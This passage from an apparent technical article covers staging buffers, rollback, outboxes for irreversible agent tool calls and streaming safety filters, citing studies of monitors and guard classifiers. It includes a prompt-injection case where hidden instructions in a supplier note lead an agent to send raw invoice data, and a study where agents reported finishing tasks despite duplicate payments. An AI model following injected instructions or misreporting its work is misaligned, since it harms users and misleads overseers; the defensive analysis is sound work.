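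Sherlock with full rollback comes close to the exact guarantee, apart from the usual randomness in model outputs, because every result it keeps started from an output that the verifier left unchanged. Selective rollback gives this up for fewer reruns.

### What a rollback has to track

The runtime can discard the right results only if it knows which ones used the rejected output. Suppose three researchers supply Boeing's costs, revenue and debt, and the analyst starts before the monitor has given a verdict on any of them. If the monitor then rejects the cost figure, the runtime must discard the ratio of costs to revenue but can keep the ratio of debt to revenue. To do this, it needs a record that links each ratio to its inputs. If the record shows only that the analyst read all three figures, the runtime has to discard everything the analyst wrote.

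The analyst's conversation history also contains the rejected figure. If the same agent continues, it has both 71.2 and 63.1 in its context, so the runtime has to restore the history as it was before the analyst read the cost. It also has to roll back any files, caches and summaries the analyst created in the meantime.

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AOSPEC*, avoid most of this bookkeeping by using forks, which are isolated copies of an agent's working environment. Their system speeds up agents that run commands on a computer. While the agent is still writing its next command, the system predicts the command and runs it in a fork. Each fork's record contains the predicted command and the version of the files from which the fork started, identified by a hash. When the real command arrives, the system applies one test:

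reuse the fork = (predicted command = real command) AND (starting version = current version)

If either condition fails, the system discards the fork and runs the command normally. Once a committed command changes the files, the system removes all forks from the older version without checking whether the change affected them. This discards some usable work, but it ensures that an unrecorded dependency can't cause the system to keep a bad result.

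AOSPEC also predicts what a command will return, so the agent can continue while the command runs. It keeps the continuation only if the real result matches the prediction byte for byte. Even a different process identifier causes a rejection, although Chen and colleagues suggest that the system could standardize such harmless details before comparing.

AOSPEC tests whether a prediction came true, not whether the agent's command was a good idea, so it has no monitor in the sense used here. Its records would still suit a staging buffer. The runtime could run the analyst in a fork labeled with version 1 of the cost, and merge the fork only if the monitor approves that version and the rest of the store hasn't changed.

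On a benchmark of terminal tasks, AOSPEC reduced total time by an average of 11.8 percent for models that need 20 milliseconds per token and 32.5 percent for models that need 1 millisecond. Chen and colleagues estimated these savings for a live system by replaying recorded runs at assumed model speeds. A single prediction matched the real command 11 percent of the time, and even with 32 predictions, one of them matched only 24 percent of the time. Work that starts from a staged output is usually much more likely to be usable, because the output already exists and doesn't have to be predicted. AOSPEC also versions only files, not anything else a command reads or changes, such as data on a remote server.

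Another approach is to save a snapshot at each step and restart from it if needed. *COCO* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) lets a workflow continue while a monitor checks selected steps in the background. Each snapshot includes the agent's state, its earlier prompts, its reasoning and any diagnosis of errors. If the monitor finds a fault, COCO restarts from that step and adds the diagnosis to the prompt.

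COCO doesn't stop the original run when it restarts, which Liang and colleagues acknowledge wastes resources and adds complexity. In the Boeing pipeline, this also means the first writer might finish its paragraph about rising costs after the second analyst has calculated that costs fell. If the runtime accepts whatever arrives last, the old paragraph ends up in the new report. The runtime should cancel the old steps and refuse any result that carries the rejected version number, in case a cancellation comes too late.

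On a set of mathematics problems, a workflow took 15.6 seconds on average without COCO, 22.7 seconds with COCO when the same model was agent and monitor, and 15.0 seconds when the monitor was a different model. Liang and colleagues had given the workflow without COCO an extra analysis step to balance the monitor's work, so the last figure doesn't show that background monitoring adds no time.

Liang and colleagues' tests also suggest caution about what a restarted agent reads. Sending the agent the monitor's feedback lowered the average score on two benchmarks from 69.0 to 68.3 percent, unless the system also used step-by-step reasoning. With both, the score was 72.2 percent. They attribute the drop to the wrong answer in the agent's prompt, though a difference of 0.7 points could easily be chance. The producer may need to see its rejected output to correct it, but the consumers have no use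 for it after a rollback.

A third design checks several steps together. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called SpecAgent. A small model drafts up to six or eight steps, carrying out lookups as it goes, and stops at the first action that would change anything. A large model then reads these steps and identifies the first one it can't accept. The runtime keeps the steps before that one and discards the rest, even if some of them look fine, because each step depended on what came before.

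Discarding everything after the first bad step wastes a lot of work when the small model often errs. If each step has a 90 percent chance of being acceptable, independently of the others, a six-step segment produces 4.7 usable steps on average, counting the large model's repair of the first bad one. At 70 percent, the average falls to 2.9.

On airline customer service tasks, SpecAgent succeeded in 86.0 percent of runs, the same as the large model alone, and reduced the average time from 305 to 126 seconds. On retail tasks, it succeeded in 87.7 percent of runs, compared with 88.6 percent for the large model alone, and reduced the time from 162 to 88 seconds. The time savings come largely from having a small model write most of the steps, so they don't measure the benefit of checking late. On longer business tasks, Wang and colleagues closed only 44 percent of the quality gap between the small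 and the large model.

SpecAgent's review is also less strict than a staging buffer. If a segment reaches its maximum length and contains only lookups, the runtime adds it to the history without review. If one of those lookups retrieved the wrong customer's record, the small model can base later steps on it, and the large model can catch the mistake only when it reviews a later segment.

### Correcting claims after they have spread

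Speculation is safe because the runtime isolates provisional results and can discard them. Many multi-agent systems don't isolate them, so agents revise their own claims after reading each other's unverified ones. A verifier's correction arrives several rounds later, when the claims have already changed and nobody has a record of which conclusions depended on the original versions.

*Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (2026) uses a mathematical model to ask whether late corrections can make matters worse. Its author, Igor Itkin, revised the paper in September 2026, gave it a new title and withdrew several of its stronger claims. The revision, Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, keeps the same basic equation:

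e(t+1) = (I − ηL) e(t) − ηκ e(t−δ) + ηg

The list e(t) contains each agent's error in round t. The first term moves the agents toward each other's views. In it, I is the identity matrix, L describes which agents influence which others, and η sets how far they move in one round. The second term is the verifier's correction, which has strength κ and responds to the error from δ rounds earlier. The last term, g, is a constant push from faulty agents.

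In the limiting case where the agents' influence on each other does nothing to reduce the error, and without the push from faulty agents, this becomes

e(t+1) = e(t) − α e(t−δ)

where α = ηκ is the share of the old error that the verifier removes in each round. The error dies out only if α is below a threshold:

α < 2 sin(π / (4δ + 2))

| Delay in rounds | Highest stable correction |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
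| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.618 |
| 3 | 0.445 |
| 5 | 0.285 |
| 6 | 0.241 |

Suppose the agents have long agreed on a cost estimate that is $8 billion too high, and the verifier corrects half of the error each round. With no delay, the error falls to $4 billion, then $2 billion, then $1 billion. With a five-round delay, the error reaches zero after two rounds, but the verifier is still responding to the old $8 billion error and keeps lowering the estimate. After seven rounds the estimate is $18 billion too low, and after seventeen it is $37 billion too high.

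The overshoot happens because the verifier applies an old correction to a new value. A correction that specifies a change, such as "lower the figure by 4 billion", does harm if someone has already lowered the figure. One that states the value itself, such as "the filing gives 63.1 billion", remains correct however late it arrives. Version numbers also help, because the runtime can reject a correction meant for version 1 once version 2 exists.

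In the experiments in *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief*, agents debated eight numerical questions with known answers while a program sent them corrections equal to half of an earlier error. Across five language models, the agents' estimates swung past the true value in 96 to 100 percent of runs with the longer delay and 0 to 4 percent with the shorter one. The paper originally labeled these delays 6 and 1, but its revision corrects them to 5 and 0. The paper's mathematical model predicts the same contrast for the corrected delays, because a correction of 0.5 is above the threshold of 0.285 for a delay of 5 and below the threshold of 2 for a delay of 0.

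This result is partly built into the design. A program calculated the corrections by the same rule as in the model, so agents that followed them would roughly reproduce the equation's behavior. But their errors stayed within limits where the equation predicts ever larger swings. In the revision, Itkin more cautiously reports that five of six models showed greater variability with the longer delay in an exploratory analysis.

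The first version also tested factual questions, with the relevant Wikipedia passage as evidence. On 30 questions that the model usually got wrong, a verifier of moderate strength led the debate to the right answer about 80 percent of the time. The rate was about 40 percent when agents had to adopt every correction outright, and zero when the critic had no evidence. In 360 further debates, a longer delay didn't increase the oscillation, and the paper concluded that access to evidence removes it.

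The revised paper drops that conclusion and makes no general claim that factual debates are stable. The factual tests measured an answer's distance from the truth, which can't be negative, so they couldn't have shown an estimate swinging from too high to too low. Itkin then ran a larger study with 400 new questions, but the agents declined to answer so often that the results didn't establish the direction of delay's effect. The revised paper also shows that delays in the agents' own exchanges can destabilize the model even without a verifier.

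The model applies only to agents that influence each other equally, as in a debate. It excludes one-way pipelines like the Boeing example, where the analyst reads the researcher's figure but the researcher never reads the analyst's, so the thresholds in the table don't show how long a staging buffer can take. They are more relevant to agents that repeatedly revise a shared estimate, but even that evidence comes from only eight questions, with corrections that were always calculated from the right answer. In a one-way pipeline, a late correction doesn't cause oscillation, but it has no effect unless the runtime reruns the steps that used the wrong figure.

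## Holding tool calls that cannot be undone

When the monitor rejects a figure, the runtime can discard the analyst's work and start again, because everything that used the figure is still inside the pipeline. But if an agent has paid a supplier or emailed a customer, the money or message has already left the pipeline. Rolling back the agent's memory could make things worse, because the agent would have no record of the payment and might pay again.

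Engineers of distributed systems call this the output commit problem. Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (2002), review ways for programs that exchange messages to recover from a crash by returning to a saved state. They point out that this doesn't reverse effects on the outside world, since a printer can't unprint a character and a cash machine can't recover the money it has dispensed. Before a system sends anything out, it must therefore make sure that it could recover the state behind that output after any later failure. A cash machine, for example, should save the withdrawal to storage that survives a crash before it dispenses the notes.

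This rule protects against crashes but not mistakes, since a system can safely store a wrong amount. A staging buffer also requires the monitor to have approved the action and everything it depends on.

### Which actions can run before a verdict

| Class | Examples | Can it run before the verdict? | What a rejection requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Looking up an invoice or a balance | Yes | Discarding what the agent read |
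| Reversible | Editing a file, saving a draft | Yes, if nobody else uses the result in the meantime | Restoring the old version |
| Compensable | Booking a hotel room that the agent can cancel for a fee | Only if the cancellation is reliable and the fee acceptable | A second action that offsets the first |
| Irreversible | Sending an email, making a bank transfer, deleting the only copy of a file | No | Nothing can restore the earlier state |

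A call's reversibility class depends on its details as well as on the tool. A web request that looks read-only can carry confidential data to an outside server in its address, which makes it as irreversible as an email. Deleting a file is reversible if the runtime keeps a copy. *POLAR* (2026) gives each action a graded reversibility score instead of a fixed class.

Compensation offsets an action without erasing it. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026), a study of repeated tool calls, counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it, because the customer still paid twice for a while. Whether to act before the monitor's verdict depends on the cost of cancelling. If cancelling a room costs $40 and the monitor rejects one booking in eight, booking early wastes an average of $5 per booking, which may be worthwhile if rooms are selling out.

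A saga is a series of steps that each have a compensating action. If a step fails, the system runs the compensations for the completed steps in reverse order. The agent system SagaLLM uses this method and, according to *POLAR*, generates the compensating actions when it builds the workflow. Those actions are also unverified model outputs, so a team should check them before relying on them. Most agent systems can't undo anything. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

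Some designs give people a short time to object. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends running low-risk, reversible actions at once, giving the user perhaps 30 seconds to cancel medium-risk ones, and waiting for explicit approval of irreversible ones. The middle option lets an action run if the user doesn't respond, so it doesn't meet the definition of a staging buffer.

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) tested in *Atomix* what happens when a system relies on compensation to reverse an action that cannot be reversed. Their runtime carries out reversible actions immediately and holds irreversible ones until the group of related actions is ready to commit. In 500 trials, an agent requested an email that the system should not send, for example because another tool had failed, the data was out of date or a check had vetoed the task.

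| Arrangement | Invalid emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No transactions | 500 |
| Compensation only | 400 |
| Returning to a checkpoint and retrying | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the email in the wrong class | 300 |

Every arrangement also delivered all 500 valid emails in a matching test. Two older methods stopped every invalid email too, but needed more custom code for each tool. The last row shows how much the results depend on the developer who assigns the classes. The test supplied the reasons to cancel, so it measures whether the gate holds an email when given a reason, not how well a monitor recognizes a bad email.

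Atomix's advantage was smaller for ordinary recovery. On simulated retail tasks in which 30 percent of tool calls failed, it finished 17 of 30 tasks cleanly, compared with 16 for returning to a checkpoint and at most two for the other methods.

### One payment through an outbox

An outbox is a staging buffer that stores calls an agent has requested but the runtime hasn't yet sent. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime whose outbox records each call's destination, content, provenance, authority, status and idempotency key. The key lets a service ignore a repeated request. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) adds rules for tying an approval to the action it covers.

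Suppose an accounting agent wants to pay a printing company $4,800 for invoice 2217. With both sets of rules, the payment would go like this:

1. The agent calls the payment tool. The runtime saves the call as "pending" and tells the agent that the payment is waiting. The bank receives nothing.
2. The monitor reads the exact recipient, account number, amount and currency, along with the source of each. It compares the amount with the invoice and the purchase order, and checks that the account number came from the company's own list of suppliers.
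3. The monitor approves the payment. The runtime saves an approval that contains a hash of those details and the version of the payment policy. If anyone changes the amount to $8,400, the hash no longer matches and the call needs a new verdict.
4. An adapter, a small program that holds the only credential for the bank account, compares the call with the approval. If they match, it sends the payment with its idempotency key. It accepts each approval only once.
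5. The bank confirms the payment. The adapter saves the payment number, marks the call as "sent" and passes the result to the agent. If no answer arrives, the adapter tries again with the same key, and the bank returns the original result instead of paying twice.

The provenance in step 2 can matter more than the payment details. If a fraudster emails a "corrected" account number and the agent uses it, the supplier's name, the amount and the invoice number are all still right, and the only sign of fraud is that the account number came from an email.

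Step 4 fails if the agent can access the bank's credential, because it can then pay without using the outbox. Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that a coding agent's terminal tool can typically access the user's own credentials. They assume that only the adapter holds the credential and leave each deployment to ensure this.

A payment provider can also enforce the approved terms. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol whose payment tokens are valid only for a particular amount, currency, merchant, checkout session and period, so even an adapter with a bug couldn't use one to pay someone else. But protocols can leave gaps between steps that are each valid. Jiang and colleagues modelled four protocols in a program that searches for message sequences that break a rule, and found 40 previously undocumented inconsistencies. An approval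 should therefore include every term that matters, because later steps may not check terms that the approval omits.

In *Guarded Commits*, Bindschaedler and colleagues rebuilt approval records from 271,035 existing traces of code reviews, translations and writing suggestions. They also showed that their validator rejects artificial workflow plans in which an approval step is missing or of the wrong type. These results make the design plausible, but nobody has yet measured how many bad actions it stops in a live system.

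### Sending the call exactly once

If a payment request times out, the agent can't tell whether the bank never received it, paid and lost the reply, or is still working on it. Li tested how agents handle this in a sandbox of six simulated services. Each task told the agent to perform every action exactly once. With six leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the share of runs with a duplicate depended heavily on what had happened to the first request:

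| First request | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| Took effect, but the reply was lost | 0.5% |
| Was still in progress and took effect 90 seconds later | 56% |
| Reached the service twice because of the network | 74% |

The models did well in the first case because they checked for the payment before retrying. In the second, the check found nothing because the first request hadn't taken effect yet, so they sent another. Li proves that greater skill can't prevent this, because until the first request takes effect, every check returns the same result as if the request had been lost. An agent that always completes the task after a lost request must therefore create a duplicate if the request is instead delayed long enough.

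Waiting before the check helps if the longest possible delay is short and known. With the fixed 90-second delay, a two-minute wait raised the share of runs with every action happening exactly once to 99 percent. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, the share was only 84 percent even with an assumed limit of one hour, and the average run took 50 minutes. With idempotency keys on every action and software that attached them automatically, the share was 94 percent and the average run took 1.5 minutes.

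A key prevents duplicates only if the retry reuses it. In the slow-request tests, none of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. Both retries in which the agent made up a new key caused one, as did 68 percent of the 56 retries where the first attempt had no key. The agents rarely noticed the duplicates, and in 90 percent of all runs with one, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

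The method for creating the key therefore matters. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) calculates it from the request:

key = hash(agent, type of action, content, time interval)

If the key is computed from a payment's content and the time interval, a retry in the next interval gets a new key, and the supplier could receive the money twice. Two intended payments with the same content in the same interval get the same key, so the bank ignores the second. An outbox avoids both problems because the runtime can create one key for each stored call and keep it for as long as the call exists. Bindschaedler and colleagues derive the key from the approval record, which also links each payment to the decision that allowed it.

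If a service doesn't accept idempotency keys, the adapter should stop after an unclear result and ask a person to find out what happened. Similarly, after a crash, Cordon doesn't resend a call it may already have sent unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed.

The leading models in Li's study made fewer duplicates on services where they could not check (13 percent) than on services where they could (28 to 31 percent). When they could not check, they usually asked the simulated human operator, who knew the answer.

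### When the agent needs the result

"The payment is waiting" is a good enough answer if the payment is the agent's last step. But the accounting agent also has to enter the payment number in the company's books and send it to the supplier, and the number doesn't exist until the bank has paid. There are several ways to let the agent continue:

| Method | What the agent receives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
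| Dry run | The service's opinion on whether the request would work | No payment number, and the real call can still fail |
| Simulated result | A likely answer from a model or program | The agent may use invented details as facts |
| Isolated copy | A real result from a copy of the files or database | Nobody can copy the bank |
| Splitting the task | The real result, after approval | Everything that depends on the payment has to wait |

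If the payment service offers a dry run, the pipeline can use it to detect a closed account or an insufficient balance before anyone reviews the payment. The balance can still change before the real payment.

Simulation can help an agent decide whether to request an action at all. In an example from *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026), a web agent about to click "Purchase" first has a model predict the next page, and changes its plan if that page contains an unintended charge. Longer simulations are harder to keep consistent. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes simulated tools for testing customer service agents before release, whose responses must fit the conversation and all earlier tool results. If a simulated payment of $4,800 leaves the simulated balance unchanged, the agent bases its next decision on an impossible situation.

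In a live system, an invented payment number could end up in the books. A labeled placeholder, such as "payment number: pending", is safer. The agent can write it in the ledger entry and the email, and the runtime can hold both until it has the real number to insert. The monitor's approval of the email would have to allow only that substitution.

Cordon applies an agent's file edits and deletions to an isolated copy of the workspace. The agent's later reads use that copy, so it can keep working as if the changes were real. In 15 tests with scripted failures, discarding the copy took a median of 4 milliseconds, and the task could continue correctly every time. Two common ways of restoring files with Git left a median of 73 differences and never allowed the task to continue. A more thorough Git cleanup worked in 12 of the 15 tests. However, Cordon copies the workspace for each command, which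 takes longer for larger workspaces.

For a payment, it is usually best to split the task. The agent does everything it can before the payment, such as checking for duplicate invoices and drafting the ledger entry, then waits for the real result before it finishes. *Semantic transactions*, a blog post, calls the irreversible step the pivot. The system must be able to compensate for every step before the pivot and retry every step after it until it succeeds. The agent can record the ledger entry after the payment because it can try again if the database is down, but it has to check for duplicate invoices while it can still stop the payment.

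In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), the agent can work on something else while a call awaits approval. The accounting agent, for example, could prepare the next invoice. The runtime saves the complete call and notifies the agent that approval is pending. After approval, the runtime executes the call exactly as saved.

Splitting doesn't help when two irreversible actions have to happen together. Atomix releases held actions one after another, and if the second keeps failing after the first has been released, it can only report the failure. The action that would do less harm on its own should therefore go first. For example, a payment should go before its confirmation email, because a payment without an email is easier to fix than an email confirming a payment the bank refused.

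### Approving one call or the whole sequence

A call can be harmless by itself and still complete an action the user has forbidden. In their study of approval requests, Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A supplier's note with hidden instructions leads the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, so a monitor that checks only this call will approve it.

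| What the approval covers | When | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single call | Before each action | A wrong amount or recipient | Ten payments of $900 that together exceed a $5,000 limit |
| A plan | Before the work starts | An unsuitable approach | Account numbers and file contents that don't exist yet |
| All the held calls together | Before any of them goes out | Harmful combinations | Links between steps that the runtime didn't record |

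*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists LangChain's interrupt function and ChatGPT Actions as examples of approval for single calls. Devin, a coding agent, asks a person to approve its plan and later the finished code changes. Both approvals make sense for an outbox too, because a person can stop a bad plan early and still see the actual details before anything is sent.

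Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which data went into each file and compares the combined effect with the user's restriction. It detected 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps. Without the record of each file's sources, it detected 48, and without any memory of earlier steps, only 16. It also needs complete logs, and detected 51 when some events were missing.

They then used the monitor as a gate for agents based on two small models. Forbidden actions took effect in 6 of 120 runs with one model, down from 52, and in 7 of 120 with the other, down from 58. With each model, the gate also stopped four more of the 120 legitimate tasks from finishing. The attacks came from only 24 templates, and the researchers caution that the results may not hold for attackers who adapt to the monitor.

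People also find long chains of steps difficult. Showing reviewers the combined effect of an action seemed to reduce their mistakes overall. But they approved 7 of 30 violations that depended on several earlier steps, whether they saw the combined effect or a plain log.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon's check of the whole task on 45 risky workflows. In one, an agent investigating a checkout problem runs a helper command that looks routine but also adds data to the configuration of SSH, a remote login program. Without protection, the harmful action took effect in all 45 workflows. Nine existing kinds of defense, each tested on five of the workflows, stopped 14 in total, while Cordon stopped all 45. The team wrote both the workflows and Cordon's rules, so the perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems. On ordinary tasks from two benchmarks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without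 it, which suggests that it doesn't reject much sound work.

When a reviewer approved everything, Cordon added 5.8 seconds to an average task of 25.6 seconds. When the reviewer rejected every risky action, tasks ran slightly faster than normal, but only because many ended early.

Calls that are checked together can still succeed or fail separately. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) treats a whole task as a unit that commits only if it meets all its conditions. Under that rule, if the task is to pay ten unrelated invoices, one wrong account number would block nine good payments. False rejections would also hold up about 40 percent of sound batches of ten, at the 5 percent rate in the earlier example.

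Mohammadi and colleagues recommend grouping only the actions that must take effect together. For the ten invoices, each payment would form a group with its own ledger entry and email. The monitor can still check all ten before approving any, so it can detect that they exceed the limit. Each approval should also be narrow. Cordon ties a person's approval to one action, one destination and a limited time, so a reviewer who accepts the ten payments on one screen doesn't authorize an eleventh.

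## Releasing streamed text in checked portions

Chat applications usually show an answer while the model is still writing it, which engineers call streaming. A buffer that holds the whole answer until it has been checked prevents this. At 50 tokens a second, a 600-token answer takes 12 seconds to write. If the check takes another 0.3 seconds, the user waits 12.3 seconds before seeing any text.

The usual compromise is a small buffer that holds one portion at a time. The runtime collects text until the portion is full, the monitor checks it, and the gate releases it while the model writes the next one. With portions of 200 tokens,

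first text = 200 / 50 + 0.3 = 4.3 seconds

The other two portions follow at 8.3 and 12.3 seconds. The complete answer arrives no earlier than before, but the user can start reading eight seconds sooner. The text comes in bursts, which the application can hide by displaying each portion gradually. At a display rate of 50 tokens a second, one portion finishes appearing just as the next is ready.

### Portion size and overlap

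Smaller portions let the first text appear sooner but require more checks. The table assumes a 600-token answer and 0.3 seconds per check, although in practice longer texts take somewhat longer to check.

| Tokens per portion | First text | Checks | Tokens read with a 50-token overlap | Tokens read if each check starts from the beginning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.3 s | 12 | 1,150 | 3,900 |
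| 100 | 2.3 s | 6 | 850 | 2,100 |
| 200 | 4.3 s | 3 | 700 | 1,200 |
| 600 | 12.3 s | 1 | 600 | 600 |

The model also has to take at least as long to write a portion as the monitor takes to check it, which here means portions of 15 tokens or more. With 10-token portions and one check at a time, the monitor would fall behind, and the end of the answer would appear more than six seconds after the model finished.

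The other disadvantage of small portions is lost context. If one portion ends with "Boeing's cost of goods sold was" and the next begins with "$71.2 billion", even a monitor that has the filing may approve both, because neither contains the whole claim. Portions therefore overlap. If the monitor rereads the last 50 tokens of the previous portion along with the new one, it can check the whole sentence and reject the figure.

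By then the gate has already released the overlapping text. That does no harm here, because the user has read only the start of a sentence. But if the boundary falls in the middle of a credit card number, the user has already seen half the digits. The gate can avoid this by releasing text only up to the last complete sentence and keeping the rest for the next check.

Some faults span more text than a short overlap between portions can cover. For example, a model might write in the first paragraph of an answer that costs rose and in the last that they fell. A monitor that rereads everything from the beginning can detect the contradiction, but only after the user has seen the first paragraph.

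A rejection partway through also leaves the user with only the approved beginning of an answer, which can mislead if the missing part contained an important qualification. By then, the model has written about 15 tokens of the next portion, which the runtime has to discard. If the runtime requests a new version, that version must continue from the text the user has already read.

### Holding or retracting

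The alternative is to send the text immediately, check it in parallel and retract it if the monitor finds a fault. This adds no delay, but it is no longer a staging buffer because the text is released before the check finishes.

How much a retraction helps a human reader depends on the kind of fault. Someone who reads that Boeing's costs were $71.2 billion can learn a moment later that the figure was wrong, and little harm is done unless they have already passed it on. But if the text contained another customer's address or instructions for making a weapon, deleting it from the screen doesn't remove it from the reader's memory or from a screenshot. A model writing 50 tokens a second is much faster than any reader, so a retraction may arrive before the user reaches a fault late in a long answer, though probably not before they read one in the first sentence.

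A program can act on streamed text before the runtime retracts it. If it places an order as soon as it receives a complete line, a retraction can only prompt it to try to cancel the order. If it reads answers aloud, it has already spoken the words. Programs that wait for the end of the message gain nothing from streaming, so the runtime can hold their whole output and add only the 0.3-second check. A program that has to start early should treat the text as provisional and keep its own results isolated, as in speculative execution.

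### Modes in current products

Three widely used products offer both arrangements, with different defaults. Amazon Bedrock and Azure OpenAI are cloud services that run models for customers, and NeMo Guardrails is NVIDIA's toolkit for adding checks to an application.

| Product | Default for streamed answers | Alternative | How to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Holds text until checked | Sends text at once and blocks what follows a violation | Set `streamProcessingMode` to `ASYNCHRONOUS` |
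| Azure content filtering | Holds text until checked | Sends text at once and stops the stream after a violation | Select "Asynchronous Filter" |
| NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails | Sends each portion, then checks it | Holds each portion until checked | Set `stream_first` to `False` |

AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* warns that Bedrock can't mask sensitive information in asynchronous mode. Masking replaces something like a phone number with a label, so it has to happen before the text goes out. For Bedrock's agents, AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) describes a separate setting for how much text accumulates between checks. The default is 50 characters, or about 12 tokens of English, which is slightly too little for the monitor to keep up at the speeds in the example.

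NeMo Guardrails will not stream answers through output checks unless the developer explicitly enables it. According to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, portions then contain 200 tokens by default, with 50 tokens of overlap. NVIDIA also suggests 50-token portions with 20 tokens of overlap for low latency, and a "safety-first" configuration of 300-token portions with 75 tokens of overlap, which holds each portion until it passes.

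The default, `stream_first`, saves less time than its name suggests. According to NVIDIA's description, a portion fills up before it goes out under either setting, so sending it unchecked saves only the time of the check. In the example, the first text would appear after 4.0 seconds instead of 4.3, and the user could see up to 200 tokens of a portion that then fails. Holding 50-token portions until they pass the check would show the first text after 1.3 seconds and keep unchecked text from the user, but the monitor would have less context.

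When a check fails, NeMo Guardrails sends a JSON error object and ends the stream. The receiving program has to look for this object, because otherwise it would join the streamed pieces and save a partial answer with an error message at the end.

According to Microsoft's *Content streaming*, the filter in Azure's asynchronous mode reports a violation within about 1,000 characters of the offending text, which is around 250 tokens, or five seconds of writing in the example. In Microsoft's sample, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the filter flags protected material between characters 65 and 1,056. Microsoft leaves it to the application to remove text already on the screen. It also warns that material flagged this late may fall outside its copyright commitment to customers. In both modes, customers pay for the tokens the model generated before the filter stopped it.

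The asynchronous filter also reports `check_offset`, the position up to which it has fully checked the text. An application could build its own buffer by displaying only the text before that position. Microsoft's separate interface for analyzing content, described in the *Standard Protocol Mode gRPC API Reference*, sends a similar "watermark" showing how much text it has verified as safe.

Microsoft's *Content filtering*, an older version of the Azure documentation, listed the asynchronous mode as a preview for approved customers, but it is now available to all. Some developers choose it because the default looks bad. In AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for a programming toolkit, users report that Azure's text arrives slowly and in big chunks, and that switching to the asynchronous filter helps. The page also suggests a function that smooths the stream. This makes the chunks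 less noticeable without showing unchecked text, so it is the better first step for anyone who needs a buffer.

### Classifiers that judge unfinished text

Most guard models are trained to classify complete answers. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) tested how such models perform when they classify an answer after every token. They also trained a classifier, the Streaming Content Monitor, on 29,000 pairs of prompts and answers with a label for each token. To produce the labels, a language model first marked the harmful sentences, and a simple rule then labeled the nouns, verbs and adjectives in them as harmful.

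| Classifier | Text it judges | Sound answers rejected | Harmful answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on complete answers, 1.5 billion parameters | Complete | 1.9% | 1.7% |
| The same classifier | Unfinished | 20.8% | 1.3% |
| Streaming Content Monitor, 1.5 billion | Unfinished | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| Trained on complete answers, 7 billion parameters | Complete | 6.7% | 7.7% |
| The same classifier | Unfinished | 36.8% | 1.6% |
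| Streaming Content Monitor, 7 billion | Unfinished | 2.3% | 2.8% |

A team that connects an ordinary guard model to a stream without retraining it can expect many false rejections. Training on unfinished text nearly closed the gap with classifiers that read complete answers. At 7 billion parameters, the streaming classifier beat the full-text one, but this is a weak comparison because the full-text classifier did worse at that size than its smaller version.

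The number of verdicts is part of the problem because false rejections add up over tokens, as they do over the steps of a long run. If verdicts were independent and the false-rejection rate were 0.1 percent, a classifier would stop 45 percent of sound 600-token answers when judging every token, but only 0.3 percent when judging three portions. Verdicts on neighboring tokens tend to agree, so the real difference is smaller, but the rule for combining them still matters. *NExT-Guard* (2026), which proposes a streaming check that needs no token labels, counts an answer as unsafe if a competing classifier flags it even once. Li and colleagues instead stop the answer after k harmful tokens. As k rose from 1 to 10, the share of stopped answers that were harmful grew from about 84 to 98 percent, while the share of harmful answers caught fell from about 99 to 91 percent. A higher k also lets more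 harmful words through before the stop, unless a buffer is holding them.

The 7-billion-parameter version of the classifier stopped harmful answers after 18 percent of their tokens on average, or about 75 words for a harmful answer of average length in the data. It stopped over 80 percent of the harmful answers within the first 30 percent of their tokens. These answers were easy to recognize early because almost half of their sentences were harmful. The classifier also reads the user's request, and nearly 99 percent of the harmful answers followed a harmful request, so some early stops may be due more to the request than to the answer. A wrong figure in an otherwise sound financial report lacks these early signs.

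Another approach is to predict where an answer is going. The start of a sentence about how to build a bomb may contain no instructions yet, but most ways of finishing it would. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, trained a classifier called StreamGuard to estimate this risk. For each unfinished answer in the training data, four language models wrote four continuations each, and an existing guard model scored the results from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful):

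target risk = (sum of the 16 scores) / 16

If 12 continuations score 1 and the other 4 score 0, the target is 0.75. StreamGuard learns to predict this number directly, so it doesn't need to write any continuations when it is in use. It learns from the guard model's wrong scores as well as its correct ones.

Kavumba and colleagues compared StreamGuard with Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models with one version for complete answers and another for streams. The streaming version, described in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), labels each new token as safe, unsafe or controversial. The comparison uses the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged answers that are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe answers flagged):

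F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Classifier, 8 billion parameters | Text it judges | Average F1 on six test sets |
|---|---|---|
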